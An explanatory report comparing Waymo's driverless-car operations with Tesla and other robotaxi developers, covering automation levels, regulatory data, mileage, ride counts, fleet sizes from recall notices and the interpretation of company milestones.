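# Waymo's lead in self-driving cars and how other developers compare

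## What is a self-driving car, and what would it mean to lead?

A self-driving car is one that software can drive on public roads while nobody inside steers, brakes or watches the traffic. The best-known use is the robotaxi, a car that carries passengers for hire while software drives it, with or without an employee on board. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest fleet of driverless taxis in the United States. Its rivals include the carmaker Tesla, several Chinese robotaxi companies, Amazon's subsidiary Zoox and truck developers such as Aurora. How far Waymo leads them depends on what "ahead" means and which cars count as self-driving.

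The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, avoids the term "self-driving." It says the term describes what a vehicle is doing at a given moment rather than what it can do, and that people too often apply it to cars they still have to supervise. According to NHTSA, every car on sale to the American public in mid-2026 still needed its driver's full attention.

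### Who watches the road

Engineers and regulators use a scale of six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (a car that can drive itself anywhere). SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines the current version. Only two of the levels matter much for comparing Waymo with its rivals.

At Level 2 the system steers and controls speed, but a human is responsible for watching the road. NHTSA's *Levels of Automation* condenses this to "You drive, you monitor." The person in the driver's seat counts as the driver even with both feet off the pedals, according to the chart in Autonomous Vehicle Engineering's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2021). At Level 4 the system does all the driving within a limited area, and the people in the car are passengers. (Level 3 falls in between: the system drives, but a person has to take over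 when it prompts them.)

The levels describe how responsibility is divided between the car and the human, not how well the car drives. *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, a text of the same standard, ties each level to the role that a system's design gives the human, whatever that human actually does. Someone who stops watching the road with cruise control on is still the driver. A car that crosses a city without a mistake is still Level 2 if a person has to be ready for the next one, while a Level 4 car can drive badly. In California, a company's own label doesn't settle which level a car belongs to. The *Order to Adopt* from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which contains the text of the 2026 rules, allows the DMV to judge whether a car belongs at Level 3 or above from demonstrations, other agencies' reports and press coverage.

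Every Level 4 system has an operating domain, which engineers call an "operational design domain": the places, road types, speeds and weather in which its makers designed it to drive. A shuttle that circles a business park at walking pace in sunshine can be Level 4, and so can a taxi that crosses San Francisco at night in the rain. Regulators can also limit a company to part of the domain it designed its cars for. In November 2026, the California DMV banned Waymo's cars from the state's freeways after recent incidents (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*). The ban shrank Waymo's permitted domain, whether or not its software had changed. The department called the cars an "imminent hazard", a legal term for a substantial likelihood of severe injury before investigators can finish their work.

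Inside its domain, a Level 4 car perceives, predicts and plans many times a second. To perceive, Waymo's software combines signals from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses) into a picture of the surroundings, including cyclists, parked vans and red lights. The car then predicts several paths that each road user might take and estimates how likely each one is. For example, a cyclist will probably ride straight on but may swerve around a parked van. Finally, the car compares possible paths for itself, chooses one that is safe, legal and reasonably comfortable, and converts it into steering and braking. Some developers build these steps as separate programs, while others train one large neural network to perform most of them. If the system fails or the car reaches the edge of its domain, the software must also bring the car to a safe stop by itself, which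 is the human's job at Level 2.

### Taking the person out of the car

Developers begin with a safety driver, an employee in the driver's seat who can take over at any moment. Some later move the employee to another seat, as a safety monitor who can still step in or stop the car. Miles driven under either arrangement are supervised miles. A driverless mile is driven with nobody in the car able to take over, even if a passenger is in the back. Waymo calls this "rider-only" driving and Tesla calls it "unsupervised". Driverless cars can still receive remote assistance, in which a person elsewhere answers queries from the software or suggests a path while the software keeps driving.

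Removing the safety driver is the step that separates developers, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a system makes a dangerous error once every 10,000 miles, and an alert safety driver catches 99 of every 100 such errors. Together they will crash about once every million miles, which sounds excellent. Without the driver, the same software would crash 100 times as often. Short demonstrations reveal little of this, because someone who rides in the car for 1,000 miles has about a 90% chance of seeing no dangerous error.

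Better software does not necessarily make a supervised car safer. *Level 2 Automated Vehicle Safety*, an essay on driver assistance, describes how people who supervise a capable system stop paying attention because it rarely needs them. Suppose the invented system improves tenfold, to one dangerous error in 100,000 miles, but its supervisor now catches only 90% of them. The crash rate is still one in a million miles. A supervised car's safety record therefore depends on both the driver and the software, and an outsider has no good way to separate their contributions. A driverless car's record comes much closer to measuring the software, though remote assistance also affects it somewhat.

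There is also a commercial reason. A robotaxi with an employee in it still has the labour cost of an ordinary taxi, and the car is more expensive.

California first allowed driverless testing on public roads in April 2018, according to a California State Assembly (2026) background paper. Under rules the state adopted in April 2026, a company must test with a safety driver and then without one before it can apply to run a commercial service, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Each testing phase requires 50,000 miles for cars and 500,000 for heavy trucks, along with a structured argument that the vehicle is safe. Fifty thousand miles is enough to reveal a system that often drives badly, but it shows almost nothing about the risk of deadly crashes, because they happen far less than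 once every 50,000 miles.

Waymo took eleven years to get from its first project to a driverless service anyone could use. Google started the work in 2009, aiming to drive ten uninterrupted 100-mile routes in Toyota Priuses, according to the company timeline in Waymo's *Our mission is to be the world’s most trusted driver*. In 2015 Steve Mahan, who is legally blind, rode through Austin, Texas, in a prototype with no steering wheel or pedals. The project became a separate company under Alphabet the next year. Members of the public around Phoenix, Arizona, began taking trial rides in April 2017, and Waymo launched its commercial service, Waymo One, in December 2018 (Waymo, 2018). Safety drivers still sat in the cars at first. In 2020 Waymo opened rides without them to everyone in its Phoenix service area. In San Francisco, selected members of the public could take driverless rides in 2022.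 In August 2023 California approved permits for Waymo and Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary at the time, to charge fares there, according to CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs*. Waymo dropped its waiting lists in San Francisco and Los Angeles in 2024.

### Five meanings of "ahead"

People who argue about which company leads often mean different things by "lead". They may mean the company that has done the most driverless driving, the one with the widest operating domain (its cars can handle freeways or snow, for example, where others can't), or the one with the best safety record, usually measured by crashes of a given type per mile driven. Some engineers care more about which cars need the least human help. Investors tend to ask who can expand most cheaply, which depends on the price of the car and the work needed to start service in a new city.

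Consider two invented companies, Alder and Birch.

| Measure | Alder | Birch | Ahead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Driverless miles so far | 100 million | 10 million | Alder |
| Operating domain | City streets, dry weather or light rain | City streets and freeways, rain and snow | Birch |
| Injury crashes per million driverless miles | 1.0 (100 crashes) | 0.8 (8 crashes) | Birch |
| Miles between requests for remote assistance | 1,000 | 200 | Alder |
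| Price of a car; time to open a city | $150,000; six months | $50,000; six weeks | Birch |

Birch leads on three of the five measures, but adding them up would be a mistake, partly because its safety lead is weak. If Birch's cars were exactly as dangerous per mile as Alder's, they would average about ten injury crashes in 10 million miles, and they would have eight or fewer by chance about one time in three. Birch also drives on freeways, where crashes per mile are usually rarer than on city streets, so some of its advantage may reflect where it drives.

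A company can also improve one measure in ways that worsen another. Alder could lower its crash rate by keeping its cars away from the most dangerous junctions, but that would narrow its domain. Birch may be coping with snow only because its remote staff answer so many requests, which would also weaken its claim to cheap expansion. If each fleet drove a million miles a day, Birch's staff would handle 5,000 requests and Alder's would handle 1,000. A company that publishes only its best figure may therefore give a poor idea of where it stands, even if that figure is accurate.

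The first four measures describe past results, but the prospect of cheap expansion is a forecast, so a company with very few driverless miles can still have a serious claim to lead on it.

### Who collects the figures

Much of what outsiders can check comes from three public bodies, two of them in California.

The California DMV oversees the safety of self-driving vehicles. It has collected companies' test mileage and their disengagements, which are switches from software to human control because the software failed or the human judged it necessary. Companies with testing permits drove more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 30, 2025, according to the DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026). That total excludes testing in other states and testing of systems below Level 3. The 2026 rules shift reporting towards system failures, immobilized vehicles and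 hard braking, and require mileage figures for commercial service as well as testing.

The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) regulates passenger service. A company needs a DMV permit before it can apply for a CPUC permit, according to Commissioner Baker's proposed ruling, *Track 1A Decision* (2026). With a CPUC pilot permit, a company can offer only free rides, and it needs a deployment permit to charge fares. CPUC's *AV Program Quarterly Reporting* lists the data that companies in the pilot programs must supply, including each vehicle's passenger-service miles, the number of passengers on each trip and the time cars spend waiting between trips. In November 2024 the CPUC (2024) added requirements to report cars that get stuck and to give detailed accounts of incidents on individual trips. Not all reported data is public, since Waymo and Cruise claimed confidentiality for parts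 of their deployment reports through early 2024.

Tesla's ride service in California does not send the CPUC this autonomous-vehicle data. Its cars use a Level 2 system that a human driver supervises, so the reporting rules for Waymo and Zoox do not apply, according to EVXL's *Tesla’s California “Robotaxi” Is a Limo Service, State Regulator Confirms* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot use the data to compare Tesla with Waymo and Zoox.

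NHTSA collects crash reports under its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, first issued in 2021. The reporting threshold depends on the level of automation. For a Level 2 car, the order requires a report if the system was in use within 30 seconds of a crash that killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an air bag or struck a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian. For systems at Level 3 and above, companies must also report crashes that cause only property damage, if the damage reaches a certain amount. A minor crash can therefore appear in the federal data if it involves a Waymo car but not if it involves a Tesla under human supervision. The order also doesn't require companies to report their fleet sizes or the miles they drive, so calculating a crash rate requires mileage from another source, which for driverless cars is usually the company itself.

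## How much driverless driving does Waymo do?

By the end of June 2026 Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million driverless miles. In November the company had about 4,500 cars and reported giving "over half a million" rides a week. Waymo publishes its mileage in some detail but gives its rides only as an occasional round number. It rarely says how many cars it has, so outsiders get that figure mostly from its safety recalls.

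### Miles

The total of 271.3 million miles comes from Waymo's safety web page and includes the miles that cars drive empty on the way to a pickup. The page lists 92.1 million miles in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta. These five metropolitan areas account for the whole total, so it leaves out Miami, Dallas and the other cities where Waymo started more recently.

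Phoenix comes first because Waymo has driven there longest, but the Bay Area is busier now, with more than twice as many cars. A lifetime total is a poor guide to how much Waymo currently drives, but subtracting one total from the next gives the current pace. In June 2026 Waymo reported more than 220 million miles through the end of March, so it added at most 51.3 million in the second quarter, or about 3.9 million a week. Chowdhry (2026), in *Waymo*, gives a total of 170.7 million through December 2025. That works out at about 3.8 million a week for the first quarter, so the pace barely changed in the first half of the year.

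Waymo itself gave a slightly higher figure. It wrote in March that it was driving "over 4 million miles weekly", and it used almost the same words in June. The difference could come from driving in the cities that the safety page leaves out.

Announcements of round totals are much less useful for this sort of arithmetic, because they can come late. Waymo announced 200 million miles on February 23, 2026, according to *Alphabet's Waymo Breaches Fresh Milestone* (Ashraf, 2026), almost exactly when the quarterly totals imply that it got there. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said at the end of October that Waymo had passed 300 million, according to *Alphabet：Waymo自动驾驶里程已超3亿英里* (观点新媒体, 2026). But Waymo must have passed that total before October began, because its cars drove 33.3 million miles in California alone between July and September. Treating 300 million as the current total when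 Pichai spoke would imply that Waymo had driven only 29 million miles in four months, less than half its earlier pace.

The highest recent figure for Waymo's pace is 6 million miles a week by November 24, 2026. It is second-hand, from a prediction about Waymo's ride numbers by FutureSearch, a forecasting service. Waymo had just paused driverless freeway rides nationwide (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*), and storms stopped its Bay Area service from November 23 until a gradual restart on November 25. The figure is more likely to describe the pace before those interruptions than the miles driven that week.

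### Paid rides

Outsiders depend on what Waymo and Alphabet choose to announce for ride counts. The series starts with 50,000 paid trips a week across Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles, a figure that Donnelly's *Waymo's robotaxis now make 50,000 paid trips every week* took from a Waymo post. Human Progress' *Waymo has doubled its weekly robotaxi rides in less than a year* quotes the next two figures. Levin's *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year* reports the rise from 250,000 to 500,000 weekly rides, and the remaining figures are from FutureSearch.

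| Date | Announced paid rides a week, all cities |
| --- | --- |
| May 2024 | 50,000 |
| August 2024 | 100,000 |
| February 2025 | 200,000 |
| April 2025 | 250,000 |
| February 2026 | More than 400,000 |
| March 2026 | 500,000 |
| November 2026 | "Over half a million" |

Waymo's weekly rides grew tenfold in under two years, and then the announced figure stopped changing. According to FutureSearch, Alphabet gave no weekly figure on its July or October earnings calls, and a Waymo spokesperson gave the figure of "over half a million" on November 17. That could mean 510,000 or 740,000 rides a week.

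Levin also reported that one of Waymo's co-chief executives had given Bloomberg a target of 1 million rides a week by the end of 2026. That target now looks out of reach. FutureSearch's median forecast for the figure that Alphabet or Waymo will report around the next earnings call, in early 2027, is 650,000, with only a one-in-ten chance of more than 880,000. The target had looked ambitious but reasonable in March, when Waymo announced 500,000 rides a week, because the company had nine months to double that number and its last doubling had taken eleven.

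### California's records as a check

Readers can check these announcements against the ride data that Waymo files each quarter with the CPUC, California's regulator of passenger services. Waymo supplies the numbers, so they aren't independent, but the commission decides what Waymo must count and when, and Waymo can't skip a quarter with disappointing figures.

In the last quarter of 2025, people in California requested 3.9 million Waymo trips and the company fulfilled 95.5% of them, according to Robotaxi Tracker's *Waymo 2025 deployment data*, a compilation of the CPUC filings. That makes about 3.7 million completed rides, or 283,000 a week. The national figure announced a few weeks later was more than 400,000 a week. Phoenix, Austin and Atlanta would have to supply most of the difference, which seems plausible for three established services. The share of requests fulfilled stayed between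 95.0% and 95.9% throughout 2025, even though requests rose 40% in the final quarter, so Waymo's fleet seems to have kept up with demand.

The 2026 filings help explain why the announced figure stalled. Hubbard (2026) reports in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that California rides fell from a peak of 330,400 a week in April to about 315,000 in June and 288,000 in July and August. The dip roughly coincides with a suspension of freeway driving that lasted more than two months and ended in late July. With rides falling in its biggest market, Waymo had little reason to publish a new number. Rides then rose to a record 357,000 a week in September, which was only 8% above the April peak but 50% above September 2025.

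### Why miles grew faster than rides

Waymo's rides in California fell 3% between the second and third quarters, to 4.08 million, but the miles its cars drove there rose 18%, to 33.3 million. The share of miles driven with no rider on board rose from 41.1% to 47.9%. By these figures, miles without a rider grew by about 4.4 million, roughly 85% of the total increase, while miles with a rider grew by about 0.7 million.

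A robotaxi drives empty on its way to a pickup, and also when it has no ride assigned and is heading for a charger, a depot or a district where the software predicts demand. Driving with no ride assigned grew fastest, by 50% in one quarter. Hubbard offers three possible reasons, but the filings don't show which is right. Waymo may have added cars faster than customers in a slow summer. It may have been sending cars into districts it was preparing to open. Or the cars may have been badly distributed while freeway access was only partly restored. Having too many cars would be the most worrying for Waymo's business, because an empty car costs money to run and earns none, while preparing to open new districts would be an ordinary cost of growth.

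Longer trips account for the rest. The average ride in California rose from 3.93 miles to 4.25. Freeway rides resumed only partway through the quarter, so Hubbard suspects that airport trips and a larger service area also lengthened trips. Outside California, driverless testing in cities not yet open to passengers would also add miles without adding rides.

Miles are therefore a good measure of how much driving experience Waymo's software gets, since a junction is just as hard to cross without a passenger. But they are a poor measure of how many people use the service, so the reported rise from 3.9 million to 6 million miles a week probably doesn't mean that Waymo has 50% more customers.

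### Counting cars from recall notices

Waymo's recalls reveal the approximate size of its fleet. Its cars run shared software, so a software fault usually affects nearly all of them, and Waymo has to tell NHTSA how many cars have the fault. Waymo also owns all the potentially affected vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), whereas an ordinary carmaker's recalled cars belong to thousands of customers and some have already been scrapped.

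| Recall filed | Vehicles | Generation of driving system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Fifth |
| May 2026 | 3,791 | Fifth and sixth |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Fifth |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | – |

The first count is from *Vehicle may pass a stopped school bus* (2025), a summary of the December recall, and the second is from Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue*. The June figure is from a letter NHTSA sent to Waymo (2026), and the November figure is from Hale's *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (2026).

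Recall counts only approximate the size of Waymo's fleet. The December recall applied to cars running software from before November 5, 2025, so it describes the fleet about a month before the filing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) shows that the June recall covered only the fifth-generation system, and Waymo already had some sixth-generation cars by then. Its whole fleet in June was therefore probably larger than 3,871, and FutureSearch's estimate that the fleet grew 16% between June and November may be slightly too high. Recalls also include cars that are being repaired, used for testing or waiting to enter service. Still, an error of a few hundred cars wouldn't change the trend of somewhat under 50% growth in a year.

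### Cities and service areas

*4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) reproduces a breakdown of Waymo's cars by city that Bloomberg published on September 1, 2026. Recall notices do not show where the cars are.

| Metropolitan area | Cars | Service area (square miles) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| San Francisco | More than 1,200 | More than 330 |
| Los Angeles | More than 900 | More than 120 |
| Phoenix | More than 500 | 350 |
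| Austin | More than 300 | 150 |
| Atlanta | More than 200 | More than 100 |
| Miami | More than 200 | 100 |
| Nashville | More than 100 | 60 |
| Dallas | 100 | 50 |
| Orlando | More than 50 | 60 |
| Houston | More than 50 | 50 |
| San Antonio | Dozens | More than 60 |
| Denver | Dozens | 60 |
| San Diego | Dozens | 50 |
| Tampa | Dozens | 50 |

Waymo's service is still concentrated in a few places. San Francisco and Los Angeles have more than half the cars, and the eight smallest fleets together make up perhaps a seventh. Los Angeles has about 7.5 cars per square mile and Phoenix about 1.4, so a large service area does not necessarily mean a large fleet.

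The areas in the table add up to about 1,600 square miles. In late October Waymo announced nearly 250 more across Los Angeles, Nashville, Orlando, San Diego and the Bay Area. It was also carrying selected riders in a 24-square-mile part of Las Vegas. Counting Las Vegas and the areas on Bloomberg's list, Waymo served 15 metropolitan areas at the end of October 2026, up from three at the start of 2025.

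City counts depend on what is counted, though. Herger's article gives 13 metropolitan areas in its first sentence, lists 14 in its table and then suggests 15, by counting San José separately from San Francisco. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported that Waymo was deploying cars to 15 cities in mid-August, before paid service began in Denver, San Diego and Tampa. A count of only the places where anyone can download the app and get a ride would have risen later, because San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa did not open to everyone until October 14.

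The area in regulatory filings can be even more misleading. Waymo's CPUC filing for the third quarter of 2026 lists 6,298 census tracts (small districts used by the US census) in 18 counties, up from 1,796 tracts in five. The list grew after the commission approved a much larger territory in August. Waymo said it would expand into it gradually, and the public version of the filing hides the number of trips in each tract. Hubbard calls the list "a statement of intent", which seems right.

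Bloomberg's breakdown can also be used to estimate Waymo's national ride figure, which the company has not updated. California had about 57% of Waymo's cars in September and 357,000 rides a week, so the national total would have been about 630,000 if cars elsewhere were equally busy. They may have been less busy, since many of those services were new. FutureSearch's own range, based mainly on the growth in miles and cars, is 550,000 to 700,000. Herger's estimate is higher, at about 4 million rides a month, or more than 900,000 a week, but it starts from 1.4 million monthly rides in the Bay Area alone, which is roughly what the CPUC data show for all of California in the second quarter.

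### What one car does in a day

Dividing these figures by one another gives a rough picture of a single car's day and tests whether the figures are consistent. March 2026 is the best month to start with because Waymo announced both a mileage rate and a ride figure then. A straight line between the December and May recall counts gives an estimated March fleet of about 3,600 cars. The calculation also assumes that every car worked every day.

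- **Miles:** 4,000,000 a week ÷ 7 days ÷ 3,600 cars ≈ 159 miles per car per day.
- **Rides:** 500,000 a week ÷ 7 days ÷ 3,600 cars ≈ 20 rides per car per day.

The last assumption is false, because some cars are always out of service. If a fifth of them were out of service on a typical day, each working car drove about 198 miles and gave about 25 rides. Either way, the fleet drove 8 miles for every paid ride.

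According to California's records, Waymo's cars there drove about 362,000 miles and gave about 44,000 rides each day in the third quarter. Spread over roughly 2,150 cars, that is 168 miles and 21 rides per car a day, again with about 8 miles of driving for each ride. The two results are close enough to suggest that Waymo's March announcements were about right.

The reported 6 million miles a week fits less well. Across 4,488 cars, it would mean 191 miles per car per day, a fifth more than in March. At 8 miles per ride, it would also imply about 750,000 rides a week, which Waymo would have good reason to announce. California's mileage suggests a lower national pace in the third quarter, about 4.6 million miles a week, if the state kept its second-quarter share of about 55% of Waymo's published miles. Reaching 6 million by late November would then have required 30% growth in a few months. That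 is possible, given how quickly empty driving was growing and how many cities were new, but the 4.6 million estimate is better supported.

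## How close is Tesla?

In early December 2026, Tesla's robotaxis were driving about 230,000 miles a day, or 1.6 million a week. That is roughly 27% to 35% of Waymo's likely pace. As recently as June, Tesla seems to have had only a few dozen robotaxis in service. Customers using Tesla's driver-assistance software drive far more miles than either robotaxi fleet, but they watch the road themselves. How close Tesla looks depends a good deal on whether those supervised miles count.

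### From ten cars to more than a thousand

Tesla opened its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with about ten Model Y cars, according to S&P Global's *Tesla launches driverless Model Y robo-taxi service in Austin with safety monitors*. An employee sat in the passenger seat as a safety monitor. Tesla invited selected customers, many of them prominent online supporters of the company, and charged them a flat $4.20 a ride.

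A month later Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said the service would reach half the US population by the end of the year. By then it operated only in Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area, and the Bay Area cars had human drivers (Carscoops, 2026). Tesla's robotaxis had driven about 700,000 paid miles through November 2025, all supervised (Fortune, 2026).

Tesla gave its first public rides without a monitor in January 2026. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, announced them on January 22 and said Tesla was starting with a few such cars mixed in with the rest, according to Supercar Blondie's *Tesla makes history in Austin with first public Robotaxi rides* (2026). Employees followed in a second car at first, according to Dow's *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* (2026). Tesla later dropped the trailing cars, though its staff can still occasionally drive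 a robotaxi remotely. The miles with a trailing car were driverless, since nobody in that car could grab the wheel, but Tesla was clearly not ready to let the robotaxis drive without employees nearby.

Growth stayed slow until the summer. After a new law took effect on May 28, Texas published the number of driverless vehicles each company was authorized to run. Tesla had 42, Avride (another robotaxi developer) had 317 and Waymo had 577, according to Electrek. Robotaxi Tracker, which relies partly on sightings by volunteers, had found only 31 active Teslas across all markets in the previous seven days, 14 of them without a monitor.

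The volunteers' count of 31 cars is probably too low. New Market Pitch's *Is Tesla losing the robotaxi race today?* puts Tesla's cumulative paid miles at about 1.7 million in the first quarter of 2026, and Juurikas's *Tesla Robotaxi passes 2.4 million paid miles* (2026) gives 2.4 million through the end of June. The difference is about 54,000 miles a week. With 31 cars, each would have had to drive nearly 250 paid miles a day, while Waymo's cars average about 160, including miles driven empty.

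In January Tesla had also said it would start service in seven more cities by the middle of the year. Two of them, Dallas and Houston, opened in time, with small service areas, according to S&P Global's *Tesla robo-taxi expands to Dallas and Houston amid safety concerns*. Miami followed in July. It was the first city where Tesla ran its cars without a safety monitor from the first day, according to The Next Web's *Tesla brings its Robotaxi to Miami, and drops the safety monitor*. Orlando and Tampa opened the same month, but Tesla was still preparing Phoenix and Las Vegas.

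Driverless miles then rose quickly because Tesla was removing monitors from most of its cars outside California. On July 22, six months after the January rides, it reported a total of 380,000 driverless miles, which Dow notes is less than an average American drives in a lifetime. Six weeks later, on September 3, it reported 1 million. By mid-October, its cars were driving more than half a million driverless miles a week.

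### Cities, service area and Cybercabs

As of September 2026, Tesla ran cars without monitors in Austin, Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa, according to James's *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (2026). In the Bay Area, its seventh market, an employee still supervises every ride. James attributes this to California's permitting rules, but Waymo carries passengers there under the same rules without anyone at the wheel. Tesla lacks the permits, and as of February it had not applied for them, according to EVXL's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* (2026).

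Tesla's Austin service area grew from about 272 square miles earlier in 2026 to 443 in November and 689 at the start of December, according to IT之家's *特斯拉Robotaxi车队行驶里程突破1000万英里，奥斯汀服务区扩大56%* (2026). The latest expansion runs north through the suburbs of Round Rock and Cedar Park. Waymo's Austin area was 150 square miles in September. However, enthusiasts have found that the app doesn't accept bookings in some parts of Tesla's mapped area, so the area passengers can use is smaller than the map shows.

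Many of the newer cars are Cybercabs, two-door vehicles that Tesla designed as robotaxis, with no steering wheel or pedals. Smart Cities Dive (2026) reported that in July only employees were riding in them, at Tesla's Austin factory. Tesla put the Cybercab into public service in September. At the start of December, the cars carried passengers only in Austin and Dallas, and Tesla planned to add Miami on December 10.

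Tesla said in October that it had more than 300 Cybercabs in service in Austin. By early December the company had registered more than 1,000 in Texas, IT之家 reports, but a registered car may not have carried passengers yet. Robotaxi Tracker put Tesla's whole robotaxi fleet, including Model Ys, at more than 1,300 vehicles. By comparison, Waymo's November recall covered 4,488 vehicles.

### Does the 10 million include supervised miles?

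On December 2 Tesla announced that its robotaxis had driven more than 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari points out in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that Tesla didn't make clear whether the figure includes supervised miles, or test driving from before paid rides began. A Chinese report of the announcement, 每日经济新闻's *特斯拉无人驾驶网约车服务累计里程已超1000万英里* (2026), does little to clarify whether the miles were supervised, because Chinese speakers also use the term it uses, which literally means "driving with no person", for self-driving in general.

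Earlier totals offer a better check. Tesla's first robotaxi safety report gave 4.99 million kilometres, or 3.1 million miles, through October 18, according to DoNews' *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026). That makes four points on the curve:

| Period in 2026 | Miles added | Days | Average per week |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Up to July 22 | 380,000 | – | – |
| July 22 to September 3 | 620,000 | 43 | 101,000 |
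| September 3 to October 18 | 2.1 million | 45 | 327,000 |
| October 18 to December 2 | 6.9 million, if all 10 million are driverless | 45 | 1.07 million |

The October total of 3.1 million miles is uncertain because DoNews' item is machine-generated and lists California, where Tesla's cars have drivers, among the places covered. Still, the total can't include all of Tesla's supervised miles. The robotaxis had driven 2.4 million paid miles by the end of June, most of them supervised, which would leave only 700,000 for the next three and a half months. Tesla drove 620,000 miles with no monitor on board between July 22 and September 3 and another 558,000 in the week ending October 18, for a total of almost 1.2 million.

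We can estimate how many driverless miles Tesla added after October 18 from its daily pace. That pace was about 80,000 miles a day in the week of October 18 and, according to IT之家, 230,400 a day in early December.

- **If the pace rose in a straight line,** it averaged 155,000 miles a day. Over 45 days that is 7.0 million miles, for a total of 10.1 million.
- **If the pace rose by the same percentage each day,** it averaged 142,000 miles a day. Over 45 days that is 6.4 million miles, for a total of 9.5 million.

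Both totals are close to 10 million without supervised miles. Supervised miles would add at least 2 million (the 2.4 million paid miles through June minus the 380,000 driverless miles), bringing the count to at least 11.5 million by December 2. In that case, Tesla would have passed 10 million at least a week before it said so.

So the 10 million miles are probably all driverless, or nearly all. This isn't certain, because the calculation estimates the last six weeks from the figures at the start and end of that period instead of adding up each week's figure, and companies sometimes announce milestones late, as Waymo did with its 300 million miles. The calculation also depends heavily on the figure of 230,400 miles a day, for which IT之家 gives no source. That figure is at least believable, since it works out to 177 miles per day for each of 1,300 cars, a little more than Waymo's cars drive.

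### Weekly miles and the contest in Austin

Waymo averaged 3.9 million driverless miles a week from April to June 2026, about 39 times Tesla's average between late July and early September. In mid-October the ratio was seven to one. By early December Tesla was driving about 1.6 million miles a week, and Waymo's spring average was 2.4 times that. Waymo's weekly mileage has probably grown since the spring. An estimate based on its California records is 4.6 million miles a week in the third quarter, which would be 2.9 times Tesla's December figure. A less certain figure of 6 million, reported in late November, would be 3.7 times Tesla's.

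Tesla closed much of the gap in weekly driving within about four months. It has still driven only 10 million miles in total, compared with more than 300 million for Waymo, which drives 10 million miles every two or three weeks.

Musk had declared victory well before this. In October an X user posted a chart of driverless miles in Austin and suggested that the battle for the city might already be over. Musk replied, "It was never a real contest." The chart came from Robotaxi Tracker, which had taken the mileage from the two companies' own reports. Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, went through the figures behind it, and they look like this with the rest of the country added:

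| Driverless miles per week | Tesla, week ending October 18 | Waymo, average for April to June |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Austin | 438,000 | 406,000 |
| Everywhere else | 120,000 | 3.49 million |
| Total | 558,000 | 3.90 million |

The chart compared Tesla's best week ever with Waymo's average from the spring. Waymo publishes its mileage about three months after each quarter ends, so no October figure was available. Tesla's Austin mileage had also jumped 30% that week, from about 337,000 miles the week before, which was below the same Waymo average.

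Waymo's mileage in Austin would have needed to grow only 8% since the spring to match Tesla's mileage for the week. Waymo's California mileage rose 18% between the second and third quarters. If its Austin mileage grew as much, Waymo was driving about 479,000 miles a week there and was still ahead of Tesla, but nobody outside the company can confirm that yet. Waymo's figures for October to December should appear around the end of March 2027, and they will give only an average for the quarter.

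By December, Musk's claim was probably true for weekly miles in Austin. Tesla's total weekly mileage had nearly tripled since mid-October, when Austin accounted for 78% of its driverless miles. Even if that share had fallen to 40%, Tesla would be driving about 645,000 miles a week in the city. Waymo's weekly miles there would need to have grown by nearly 60% since the spring to match that. These figures don't show which company carries more passengers in Austin, because they include miles driven with nobody on board.

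Outside Austin, Waymo's spring average was 29 times Tesla's October figure. Lambert points out that Waymo's operations in Phoenix, the Bay Area and Los Angeles each drove more per week than Tesla's entire network.

Another comparison also makes Tesla look better than it should, because it uses Waymo miles that were mostly driven with a safety driver at the wheel. Kothari notes that Waymo needed ten years for its first 10 million autonomous miles and concludes that Tesla's early growth looks much faster. Waymo reached that total by 2020, and its published count of driverless miles only begins that year. It would be fairer to compare those miles with Tesla's own years of supervised driving, which produced vastly more miles and, until 2026, no public driverless service.

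### Tesla's case for supervised miles

Tesla's customers use Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. Despite its name, FSD is a Level 2 system, and the owner remains legally responsible for the driving. New Market Pitch, a market blog, estimated that customers had driven 9 to 10 billion supervised miles with FSD by the middle of 2026, more than 30 times Waymo's driverless total then.

Tesla trains FSD on data from these cars. The argument for doing so is strongest for rare events, because a neural network learns better from more examples. Suppose a mattress slides off a truck into the next lane once in every 10 million miles. Waymo's driverless cars would have encountered this about 27 times by the end of June, and Tesla's customers at least 900 times, in many more towns and kinds of weather.

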